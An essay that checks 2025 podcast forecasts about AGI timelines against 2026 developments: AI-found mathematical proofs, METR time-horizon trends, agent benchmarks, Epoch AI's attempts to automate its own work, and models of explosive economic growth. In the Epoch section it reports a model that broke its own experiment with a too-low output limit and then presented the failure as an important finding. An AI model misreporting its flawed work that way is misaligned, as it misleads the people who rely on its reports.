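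Besiroglu also concluded that a model that does mathematics like a genius may still be unable to do much of a genius's ordinary work. People who win programming contests are usually good programmers too, but the two abilities are less closely linked in AI. OpenAI's o3-mini-high seemed to be the best model at contest problems in April 2025, but it wasn't the best at helping people write software.

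Patel objected to the evolutionary argument. He pointed out that no animal can book a flight or do remote work either. Long-term planning seems to be part of what separates people from animals, he argued, so it must be recent too, and AI should pick it up quickly. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that an AI with all of an animal's abilities might already be close to AGI. In his view, people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another, while an animal has to learn almost everything from experience. Patel thought a lion simply followed instincts for hunting gazelles, and would do badly if someone put it in the Sahara and told it to find lizards. Erdil expected a person with no relevant knowledge to do only slightly better.

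They didn't settle this, which is a serious problem for using the paradox to make forecasts. Planning is ancient if it means what a lion does, but recent if it means what a project manager does. Someone who expects AGI soon can choose the second description, and someone who expects it later can choose the first.

A simpler explanation for why machines do well at mathematics is that a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a company can train a model on millions of problems without anyone marking its work. For maths and chess, this predicts much the same as the evolutionary explanation, but the two differ on other skills. The evolutionary explanation would suggest that machines should write good novels, because novel-writing is a recent skill, while this one would suggest that they should struggle, because no computer can reliably check whether a novel is good.

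### The proofs of 2026

The first widely noticed discovery by a language model came in May 2026, thirteen months after the interview, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements that exceed that limit. Physics World quoted OpenAI as saying that the model had applied ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. Erdil had said he had never seen a language model make that sort of link between fields.

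Larger results followed within months. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) put the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

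On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a large number *x* is off by no more than roughly the square root of *x*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs.

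Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Then, in papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar, the model constructed "exotic" spheres, four-dimensional spaces that can be matched to an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

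*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that earlier results had left open the possibility that companies publicise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI. A success rate of one in eleven leaves plenty of room for such selection. Yudkowsky said the Riemann hypothesis result did not leave this doubt open, pointing out that people had singled out the problem decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

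Kokotajlo's explanations did fairly well. Scaffolding helped in at least one case, a result about the zeta function that an unreleased version of Claude found in August. Anthropic described a 54-hour session in which one copy of Claude did almost no mathematics itself. It gave other copies written briefs, which set a target, listed earlier reports to read and usually included a forecast of the outcome. The other copies also had to test their ideas on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is false, since an argument that works there too must contain a mistake. This is a much more elaborate version of Alexander's scratch pad. However, OpenAI's October model mostly worked from a single prompt, so an elaborate set-up with a human in the conversation wasn't always necessary. It is harder to tell whether larger models mattered, because the companies did most of this work with models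 they had not released.

The results are less relevant to Patel's original example. A computer can check a proof in hours, but finding out whether magnesium cures migraines requires a trial with patients. An AI could propose thousands of such links without anyone knowing which were discoveries.

### New concepts or new combinations

Mathematicians have looked most closely at a proof from the October release. It proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that still has most of its consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones, though number theorists had long expected that a proof would require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

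So the best-understood of these proofs is a recombination of existing ideas. This is clear evidence against Erdil's claim that models never combined ideas in interesting ways, but it isn't evidence that they can invent concepts.

Other mathematicians have described AI's work more generously. In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result, the number theorist Arul Shankar said that models could have "original ingenious ideas". James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem Claude tackled in August had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic wrote that the same result drew heavily on an existing line of research that began with techniques Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973. Both descriptions can be true, because using an old technique in a way nobody had thought of is a new idea.

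People also do much of their best mathematics by finding connections. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had told Patel in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Williams quotes him as giving both as reasons to prize the problem. By that standard, finding a surprising connection is an achievement, though it falls short of Besiroglu's conceptual schemes, which other people can use to make further advances.

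It's too early to know for the Riemann proof itself. Alpöge has described the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, combined with new ideas from Fourier analysis. But specialists couldn't make sense of his outline. One wrote to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it read as if "written by an insane person", and that only the computer-checked version made it worth taking seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A version in ordinary mathematical prose exists, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at 60,000 pages.

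Tony Zador tried to measure how the Riemann proof works without understanding it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof or any of the three proofs by people. Zador compared this to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. An AI can search across every field of mathematics at once because it has read the literature of all of them.

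If so, Patel was right to expect a huge advantage from knowing everything. But Zador is not a mathematician, and he used software to sort whole files by their names and the names of the results in them. Five proofs are also very few. Alpöge said he had let the proof grow absurdly long and bet that most of it was not needed, so some of its breadth may be unnecessary.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't bear much on what AI can do. The Riemann hypothesis is true, and nobody had managed to establish that in 167 years. AI proofs can also be readable. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is named after, says human experts have gone through the AI proof of it and understood it.

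People may yet find new concepts in the Riemann proof as they simplify it. Tao has argued that the most valuable work often comes after a first proof, when mathematicians find the right one. This could take a long time. Patel returned to these questions with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, and one part of that interview was titled "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long".

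The third ability, choosing good directions, has been tested least. Besiroglu had doubted that models could tell where to look, and people had posed all of these famous problems. The Riemann proof also seems to have needed an expert guide, which Quanta Magazine noted was unusual among recent AI results. Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then went far beyond what he could follow.

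### What the proofs mean for 2045

Someone who believed in Moravec's paradox in 2025 should have expected AI to become extremely good at mathematics. Besiroglu made this point to Patel, saying that AI would make much more progress on the things we find impressive in people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the most impressive such thing, so AI's proof fits his general view, even though it ended the lack of discoveries that he and Erdil had pointed to.

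The speed surprised almost everyone. Williams reported that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another million-dollar Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But neither pair of guests had given a date for it, so the surprise doesn't directly favor either forecast.

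Erdil's date was for AI that can do literally everything in a remote job, and proofs are weak evidence of that ability. Williams thought AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called the proof a possible "Move 37" for mathematics, after a strange and brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Erdil had reminded Patel that AlphaGo's successors turned out to be much less general than they looked.

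Still, Erdil deserves less credit for the paradox than this suggests. He and Besiroglu had cited models' lack of creativity as evidence that models were missing something important for research, and a good part of that evidence disappeared in little more than a year. The paradox also makes it too easy to explain away successes, since one can call any skill easy for machines after a machine has learned it. Avoiding this requires naming the hard skills in advance, and Besiroglu did name some, such as playing an unfamiliar video game through to the end.

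A harder problem for the pair is that AI research is at least as recent as mathematics. If evolution left people poor at maths, it also left them poor at designing neural networks, so machines should overtake people early in AI research too. The explanation based on checking answers also predicts early progress there, because a company can test whether a new training method works. Yudkowsky argued from the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI good at anything testable, including improving AI. Erdil's defence is that a researcher's job also includes a lot of ordinary, messy work. But Kokotajlo's forecast needs AI to automate only that one job at first, so the paradox supports a late date for automating remote work in general much better than for automating AI research.

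## Booking flights, playing unseen games and finishing long tasks

In most office work, the problem isn't precisely stated and a computer can't check the answer. The guests discussed several signs that AI was getting better at such work and gave dates for most of them.

| Guest | Prediction or test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI "won't be making basic mouse click errors" | End of 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | An agent can organise an office party, "but unreliably" | End of 2025 |
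| Kokotajlo | AI still can't "autonomously operate for long periods" | End of 2025 |
| Erdil | AI can book a flight | End of 2025 |
| Besiroglu | AI finishes a new video game it knows nothing about, which would be "a substantial update" | None given |

### Flights and office parties

Patel's example was organizing an office happy hour, which he considered a 30-minute task. An agent would have to invite the right people and order the food. Kokotajlo expected someone to post on Twitter that they had used an agent to run their party and it had worked. He thought anyone who relied on the agent to run their life would get mistakes funny enough to go viral.

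In July 2025, OpenAI released a product of this kind, ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI advertised it for booking travel and arranging dinner parties. The advertising is poor evidence that the agent works reliably, but Kokotajlo had predicted only that an unreliable product would come out.

A better measure of computer use in 2025 was OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. OpenAI's Operator agent scored 38% at the start of the year. Kokotajlo's team forecast 65% by the middle of the year and estimated that a skilled person would score about 70%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% in September and Claude Opus 4.5 66% in November, on a corrected version of the benchmark. Computer use therefore improved about as much as the team had expected, but a few months late. The scores don't show how many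 failures came from misplaced clicks, so they can't confirm Kokotajlo's more specific prediction.

Models still had plenty of room to improve after that. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, called OpenAI's September model "a generation ahead at using my computer". That is only one user's impression, but he normally preferred Anthropic's models.

In the second episode, Erdil complained that AI couldn't "even book a flight properly". Patel asked how much it would change his mind if AI could do so by the end of 2026. Erdil expected it by the end of 2025, so success would not count against his date of 2045. He added that nobody's job consists of booking flights, though Patel thought some people's did.

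Patel later reasoned that other computer tasks are made up of steps like booking a flight, so he took Erdil to be predicting that AI would soon be able to use computers in general. Besiroglu said booking a flight was very different from general computer use. Erdil compared Patel's argument to saying that everything people do is just moving parts of their body. Each movement is simple, but putting the movements together is hard.

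Whether Erdil's own prediction came true depends on what "properly" means. Agents could book flights by the end of 2025, but they still failed a third of OSWorld tasks, so it would have been rash to let one spend money without checking its work.

### Stuck in Mount Moon

Both pairs of guests had watched Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which Anthropic's model played *Pokémon Red*, a children's game from 1996. Patel thought it was a good sign for AI, because he didn't think Anthropic had trained the model on the game. Erdil agreed that it hadn't been explicitly trained to play, but pointed out that the internet is full of material about the game. Claude could probably give decent advice to a player stuck in Mount Moon, a cave near the start, but it had got stuck there for 48 hours when playing the game itself.

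Patel said that all it had to do was connect its knowledge to its actions. Erdil replied, "Yeah, but is that easy?"

Kokotajlo had suggested a simpler cause two weeks earlier. He noticed that Claude sometimes misread the screen and mistook its own character for one of the others. A player who can't tell where they are can get lost in a cave even if they know the way out. If that was the main problem, Claude needed to get better at reading the screen more than it needed a new ability to act on what it knew.

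Kokotajlo's explanation gained some support in May 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly the same game. An independent engineer had written software that took information from the game's memory and gave the model a map, so it depended much less on reading the screen. But the software also helped the model plan, and the run still took about 800 hours, compared with roughly 30 for a person. The model spent much of that time reasoning between moves. It's hard to say how much of the success came from making up for the model's trouble reading the screen and how much came from the engineer fixing other problems.

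### Games without guides

Patel's other example of AI acting over a long period was winning at the strategy game *StarCraft*. Erdil said that Go and chess also required some of this ability, but each was a very narrow environment. He wanted to see AI download a game released that year from Steam, an online shop for computer games, and simply play it. Most such games aren't very difficult for people.

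Besiroglu turned this into his test, in which a model would have to finish a game released after its training data ended and reach milestones that people find challenging. The game should have no tutorials and perhaps no earlier version that people had discussed online. These conditions rule out *Pokémon* and prevent a model from relying on memorised advice. Patel thought a model that had read about every human skill would find something useful for any game. Erdil answered that good training data has never existed for many skills.

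AI has since become very good at one difficult game, *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI also found rapid improvement at the sequel.

Neither game meets Besiroglu's conditions. *Slay the Spire* came out years before these models, so players have written a lot about it, and people have discussed an earlier version of the sequel online. Both are also card games with no time limit on moves, so they test planning more than seeing and reacting. Still, six months is a very short time to go from struggling to nearly always winning. If AI learns to handle unfamiliar games even roughly as quickly, it will pass Besiroglu's test long before 2040.

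### How METR measures long tasks

Patel also cited METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

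AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, because the model may finish such a task much faster than a person or fail within minutes.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Patel extrapolated this to 2030, when AI might do tasks that take a person a month or a year. He thought staying coherent for that long was fundamentally what intelligence is.

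If the horizon starts at one hour in March 2025, it reaches 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while one of 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| March 2026 | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
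| November 2026 | 7 hours | 47 hours |
| December 2027 | 26 hours | 3.4 working months |
| January 2030 | 1.9 working months | 35 working years |

Patel's extrapolation was about right for a seven-month doubling time, which gives tasks of more than five working months by the end of 2030. The bottom right figure mostly shows that the measure will stop making sense if the faster trend continues, since nobody can time a person on a 35-year task.

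METR was already running out of long tasks in early 2026. It noted in its February report that the original tasks had mostly taken its contractors eight hours or less. Cotra (2026) described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how this made the estimates less precise. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

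In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March this seemed much too low to her. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Her January prediction turned out to be very good if the old and new tasks are comparable.

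Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months implies a slightly longer average of 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different tasks. Either way, the horizon was nearly four times as long as the seven-month trend predicted.

The doubling time is also more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours.

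The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. This would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the estimated doubling time would be too long and AI's progress would look slower than it is.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Erdil objected to the kind of tasks METR used, and his objection would hold even if METR's measurements were exact. He said that METR had to make the tasks "compact and closed", with clear ways to score the results. In one, the model must get the lowest possible error on a given dataset. In another, it is given a network whose embedding matrix, the table that turns words into numbers, has been scrambled, and it must recover most of the original performance. Researchers rarely face such problems and more often have a huge body of existing code and a vague idea of what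 someone wants.

Erdil accepted that a person who did well on METR's tasks would probably be a good researcher, but thought an AI might still lack a researcher's ordinary skills.

The objection matters a lot for Kokotajlo's forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that AI Futures Project had called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If the tasks leave out most of what makes research hard, AI could reach a long time horizon on METR's measure years before it could do a researcher's job.

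METR's November tests covered some of the missing work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research and has no answer key, so the models' failure at it is close to the kind Erdil predicted.

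Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. They also found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score, but Epoch AI warned that the recent acceleration it had measured might not extend to such tasks.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

AI companies can avoid the problem of artificial tasks by recording what happens when their own staff ask agents for help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did this in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the work of making a trained model run efficiently.

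A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because researchers choose what to delegate. They may raise the agents' success rate by keeping the hardest work for themselves, or lower it by delegating long shots that take little effort to try.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a much larger gap in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes.

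These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds another source of error. Some real workplace tasks are also impossible or too badly described for anyone to do, an objection Naam discusses in the post. If more than a fifth of requests are like that, even a perfect worker cannot succeed 80% of the time. Such tasks affect the 50% figure less, so the tenfold gap seems a better guide than the 133-fold one.

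### Trying to automate Epoch AI

The test closest to Erdil's drop-in remote worker comes from Epoch AI, the organisation he and Besiroglu had left. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who submitted any of the work would have had to revise it.

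The failures often came from poor judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but packed so much into its own chart that it was hard to read.

The newer models in November's round still fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the 17-point gap on real work is strong evidence that benchmarks miss something. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a datacentre. But the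 models tended to settle for their first attempt at research tasks, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

The finding that AI failed every task is a little less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates this work. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI can do, AI will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The scores are more informative, though Hong and colleagues warned that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since models may be meeting the easier ones first.

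Mollick (2026) came to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the model. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. But he said the definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. The model's remaining weaknesses were also harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. Subtle mistakes take an expert to find, which makes it harder to replace workers with the model.

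### Fixed and growing gaps

Kokotajlo's forecast depends first on coding, where METR has measured the fastest gains. He thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, reaching that level would take 6.2 more doublings. The horizon would reach a year in October 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if each took seven.

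The earlier of these dates is a few months after Kokotajlo's own estimate of spring 2028 for the automated coder. The METR trend therefore roughly supports him on coding, but it doesn't by itself support a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For one to arrive that soon, the doublings would have to speed up, or the researcher would have to need a shorter time horizon than he thought.

If Erdil is right that METR's tasks are too tidy, and AI's time horizon on real work is ten times shorter, then the real horizon is only about a year behind, assuming both double every 3.6 months. Even Naam's factor of 133 amounts to about seven doublings, or a little over two years. A fixed gap between tidy and messy work therefore can't explain the difference between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2045.

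Progress on messy work supports Erdil's date only if it is so much slower that the gap keeps growing. Naam found some evidence of this. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the METR-based estimates or AI 2027's forecast. But this evidence covers only one company over four months. The Epoch AI scores are just as hard to interpret, since one company's newest model scored no higher than its predecessor while the other's gained 17 points.

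An average score also can't show whether a model passes Erdil's test of "literally everything". A model that meets 95% of Epoch's requirements still fails if the last 5% includes noticing that its own experiment was broken. Anson Ho, who had earlier tried to automate his own job at Epoch and found that AI failed every task, expected this to change before the end of the decade. Lifland and colleagues were much bolder, and thought AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In about thirteen months, models would have to go from meeting Epoch's standard on none of its remaining tasks to meeting such standards in every office job.

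## Whether AI that does human work would transform the economy

At the start of the second interview, Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power than before, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed in the same period, and he thought those changes may have mattered just as much. He expected very clever AI to be one of many causes of faster growth.

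Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil rejected an intelligence explosion but still expected the economy to grow by 30% a year. In their view, AI would eventually do nearly all the work people do, while factories, power stations, supply chains and demand grew alongside it. Erdil saw no fundamental reason for growth to stay as slow as it is now. Economies currently depend on people for both labour and discoveries, machines are poor replacements for them, and the population grows slowly. Companies could build AI workers much faster than the human workforce grows.

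### Inventions and the economy around them

Patel suspected that this gave research too little credit. He said the big difference between 1750 and today is that we have cameras, screens and rockets, and asked why AI wouldn't invent whatever people would otherwise have invented by 2050. Erdil answered that producing such things takes a huge amount of building, and Besiroglu added that people often work out an invention by building it. Nobody twenty years ago had a design for the solar panel of 2025, for example. Manufacturers developed it by making panels and using what they learned to make better ones.

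Erdil also used the example of the light bulb. Heating something until it glows is a simple idea, but Edison spent a lot of time testing filaments to find one that lasted and didn't waste too much energy as heat. Even then, hardly anyone could use the bulb, because American homes in about 1880 had no electricity, so he had to build power stations and run lines to the houses.

The light bulb is a good example of an invention that depended on other industries, but we can learn little from it about how long AI would have to wait for them. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and enough equipment could test many filaments at once, which would have greatly shortened the first part of Edison's work but hardly shortened the second.

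### A chip that earns a wage

Besiroglu thought economists' objections to explosive growth were usually too vague to predict a particular growth rate, and he offered Patel a calculation that did. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly matching some estimates for the human brain. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could do a job that pays $50,000 to $100,000 a year in the United States. The chip costs about $30,000, so it would pay for itself in four to seven months. Its owner could then buy a second chip and earn money from both. Besiroglu concluded that the economy might double in about a year.

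That was more cautious than his own figures. If owners spent all the earnings on new chips as the money came in, the number of chips would double every two and a half to five months. He needed a margin for error because the calculation leaves out a lot. A chip needs a server, a network, a building and a power supply, which together might cost as much as the chip itself. If the estimate for the brain is too low, it might take ten chips to do one worker's job. On the other hand, a chip can run all night, so it could work more than four times as many hours as a person.

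| Assumption | Cost | Yearly earnings | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu's figures | $30,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | 4–7 months |
| Other equipment doubles the cost | $60,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | 7–14 months |
| One worker needs ten chips | $300,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | 3–6 years |
| One chip works around the clock | $30,000 | $220,000–$440,000 | 1–2 months |

The price of chips wouldn't stay at $30,000 either. If a chip could do a worker's job, companies would want more chips than the factories could make, and new factories take years to build. A chip also can't lay bricks or lift a patient, so for that work the owner would have to buy a robot too.

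A more basic problem is that Besiroglu's figure is a doubling time for chips, which would at first be a tiny part of the workforce. By Erdil's figures, all of Nvidia's datacentre chips at the end of 2024 could have run only about four million such workers, compared with about 3.5 billion human workers worldwide. Even if the number of chips doubled every year, it would take almost ten years to match the human workforce, or nearly eight if the chips ran around the clock. The whole economy could double every year only after that, and only if everything else it needs could grow as fast.

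### Why labour and capital have to grow together

Wages would also fall as AI workers became plentiful. How far they fell would depend on what else grew, and Erdil gave Patel the numbers for working this out. Economists use output elasticities to measure how much production rises when one input rises by 1%. Erdil put the figure at about 0.6% for labour and 0.3% for capital, such as machines and buildings. If those numbers hold for large changes, output is proportional to

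*L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3,

where *L* is labour and *K* is capital. Multiplying one or both inputs by ten has these effects:

| What grows tenfold | Output | Pay for one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Capital only | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Labour only | 4.0 times | 0.4 times |
| Both | 7.9 times | 0.8 times |

Patel asked whether China's growth of over 10% a year had been the same kind of growth. Erdil said China had built up a massive amount of capital and adopted new technology, but its labour force had not grown hugely. AI would let labour and capital grow at once. To get 30% growth from capital alone, a country would have to multiply its capital by 2.4 every year. If both grew together, each would need to grow by only about a third.

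Suppose AI makes labour a hundred times more plentiful and nobody adds any capital. Under the same formula, a $50,000 job would then pay about $8,000, and Besiroglu's chip would take almost four years to repay its price. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the job would pay about $32,000 and the chip would still repay its price within a year.

Erdil's two numbers add up to 0.9, which leaves a small part of production to inputs like land that nobody can make more of. Growth from labour and capital alone would therefore slow gradually. After a hundredfold expansion, the growth rate would be 63% of what it was at the start. Better technology could more than make up the difference. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's estimate for the American economy implied that doubling research effort raises productivity by about a quarter of a doubling. If research grows with everything else, this adds about 0.25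 to the total, making it 1.15, and the growth rate would double over the same hundredfold expansion.

This is the best argument for holding both of the pair's views. A software-only singularity needs returns to research effort above 1, even if experiments need no extra compute. When labour and capital are growing too, returns above 0.1 are enough for growth to accelerate. But the estimate for the American economy rests on weak data, so the acceleration is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

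The idea that growth can feed on itself is much older than AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments on both sides, cites economist Michael Kremer's study of population and technology since one million BC. Besiroglu also recommended Kremer to Patel's listeners. As Alexander had told Patel, more people once meant more ideas. Better technology could also feed more people. AI could restore that loop because a richer economy could always build more AI workers.

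Erdil added that a company with twice as many chips gets more than twice as much work out of them, because it can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one.

### Epoch AI's model of the economy

In March 2025, a month before the interview, Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model in which AI and the economy drive each other's growth. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. The extra computing power automates more tasks and provides more AI workers for each automated task. Output rises, and the economy invests part of the increase in more AI. The model's formula for output is

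*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1 − *α* − *μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*.

*T* is the work done by people and AI, *K* is capital, and *F* is anything in fixed supply, such as land. *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents *α* and *μ* set how much capital and the fixed input matter.

The model includes bottlenecks. Tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. Adding capital quickly also costs more. Under one plausible setting, doubling the capital stock in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price, and adding capital twice that fast costs twice the normal price.

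Epoch AI still found that growth could become explosive, with more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output going back into AI. The result supports Erdil and Besiroglu because this growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In the model, *A* never changes and AI doesn't automate research. Growth comes from adding workers and capital, and from the chips and software behind the AI workers.

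The model's numbers are hard to believe. In it, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate datacentre project. Epoch AI took this as a sign of how badly the world could be underinvesting. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode on the model, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario. For an economy growing at about 3%, that would be an almost eightfold increase in the growth rate.

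Such numbers arise partly because the standard version of the model assumes a single planner who knows exactly how much computing power it takes to automate each task. Investors don't know that, and they capture only part of the benefit of the research they pay for. The model has optional settings that account for these two problems, and both settings reduce investment. The model also assumes that AI without a body can do every job. Epoch AI acknowledged that AI would probably need equipment such as robots, and that ignoring this led to some unrealistic predictions.

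Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, called the model an impressive achievement. He liked how it separates better chips, which help only companies that buy them, from better software, which improves every chip already running. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends using the model for broad patterns and warns that the numerical predictions are much less reliable.

Epoch AI also argued that if economists keep adding bottlenecks until the growth disappears, they may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. That is fair, but leaving bottlenecks out can bias a model just as much. *GATE* makes a good case that explosive growth is possible but gives little reason to expect it by any particular date.

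### Slow industries

Patel raised with the pair several objections from Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects AI to raise growth only modestly. One was Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. The industries that improve slowly then limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

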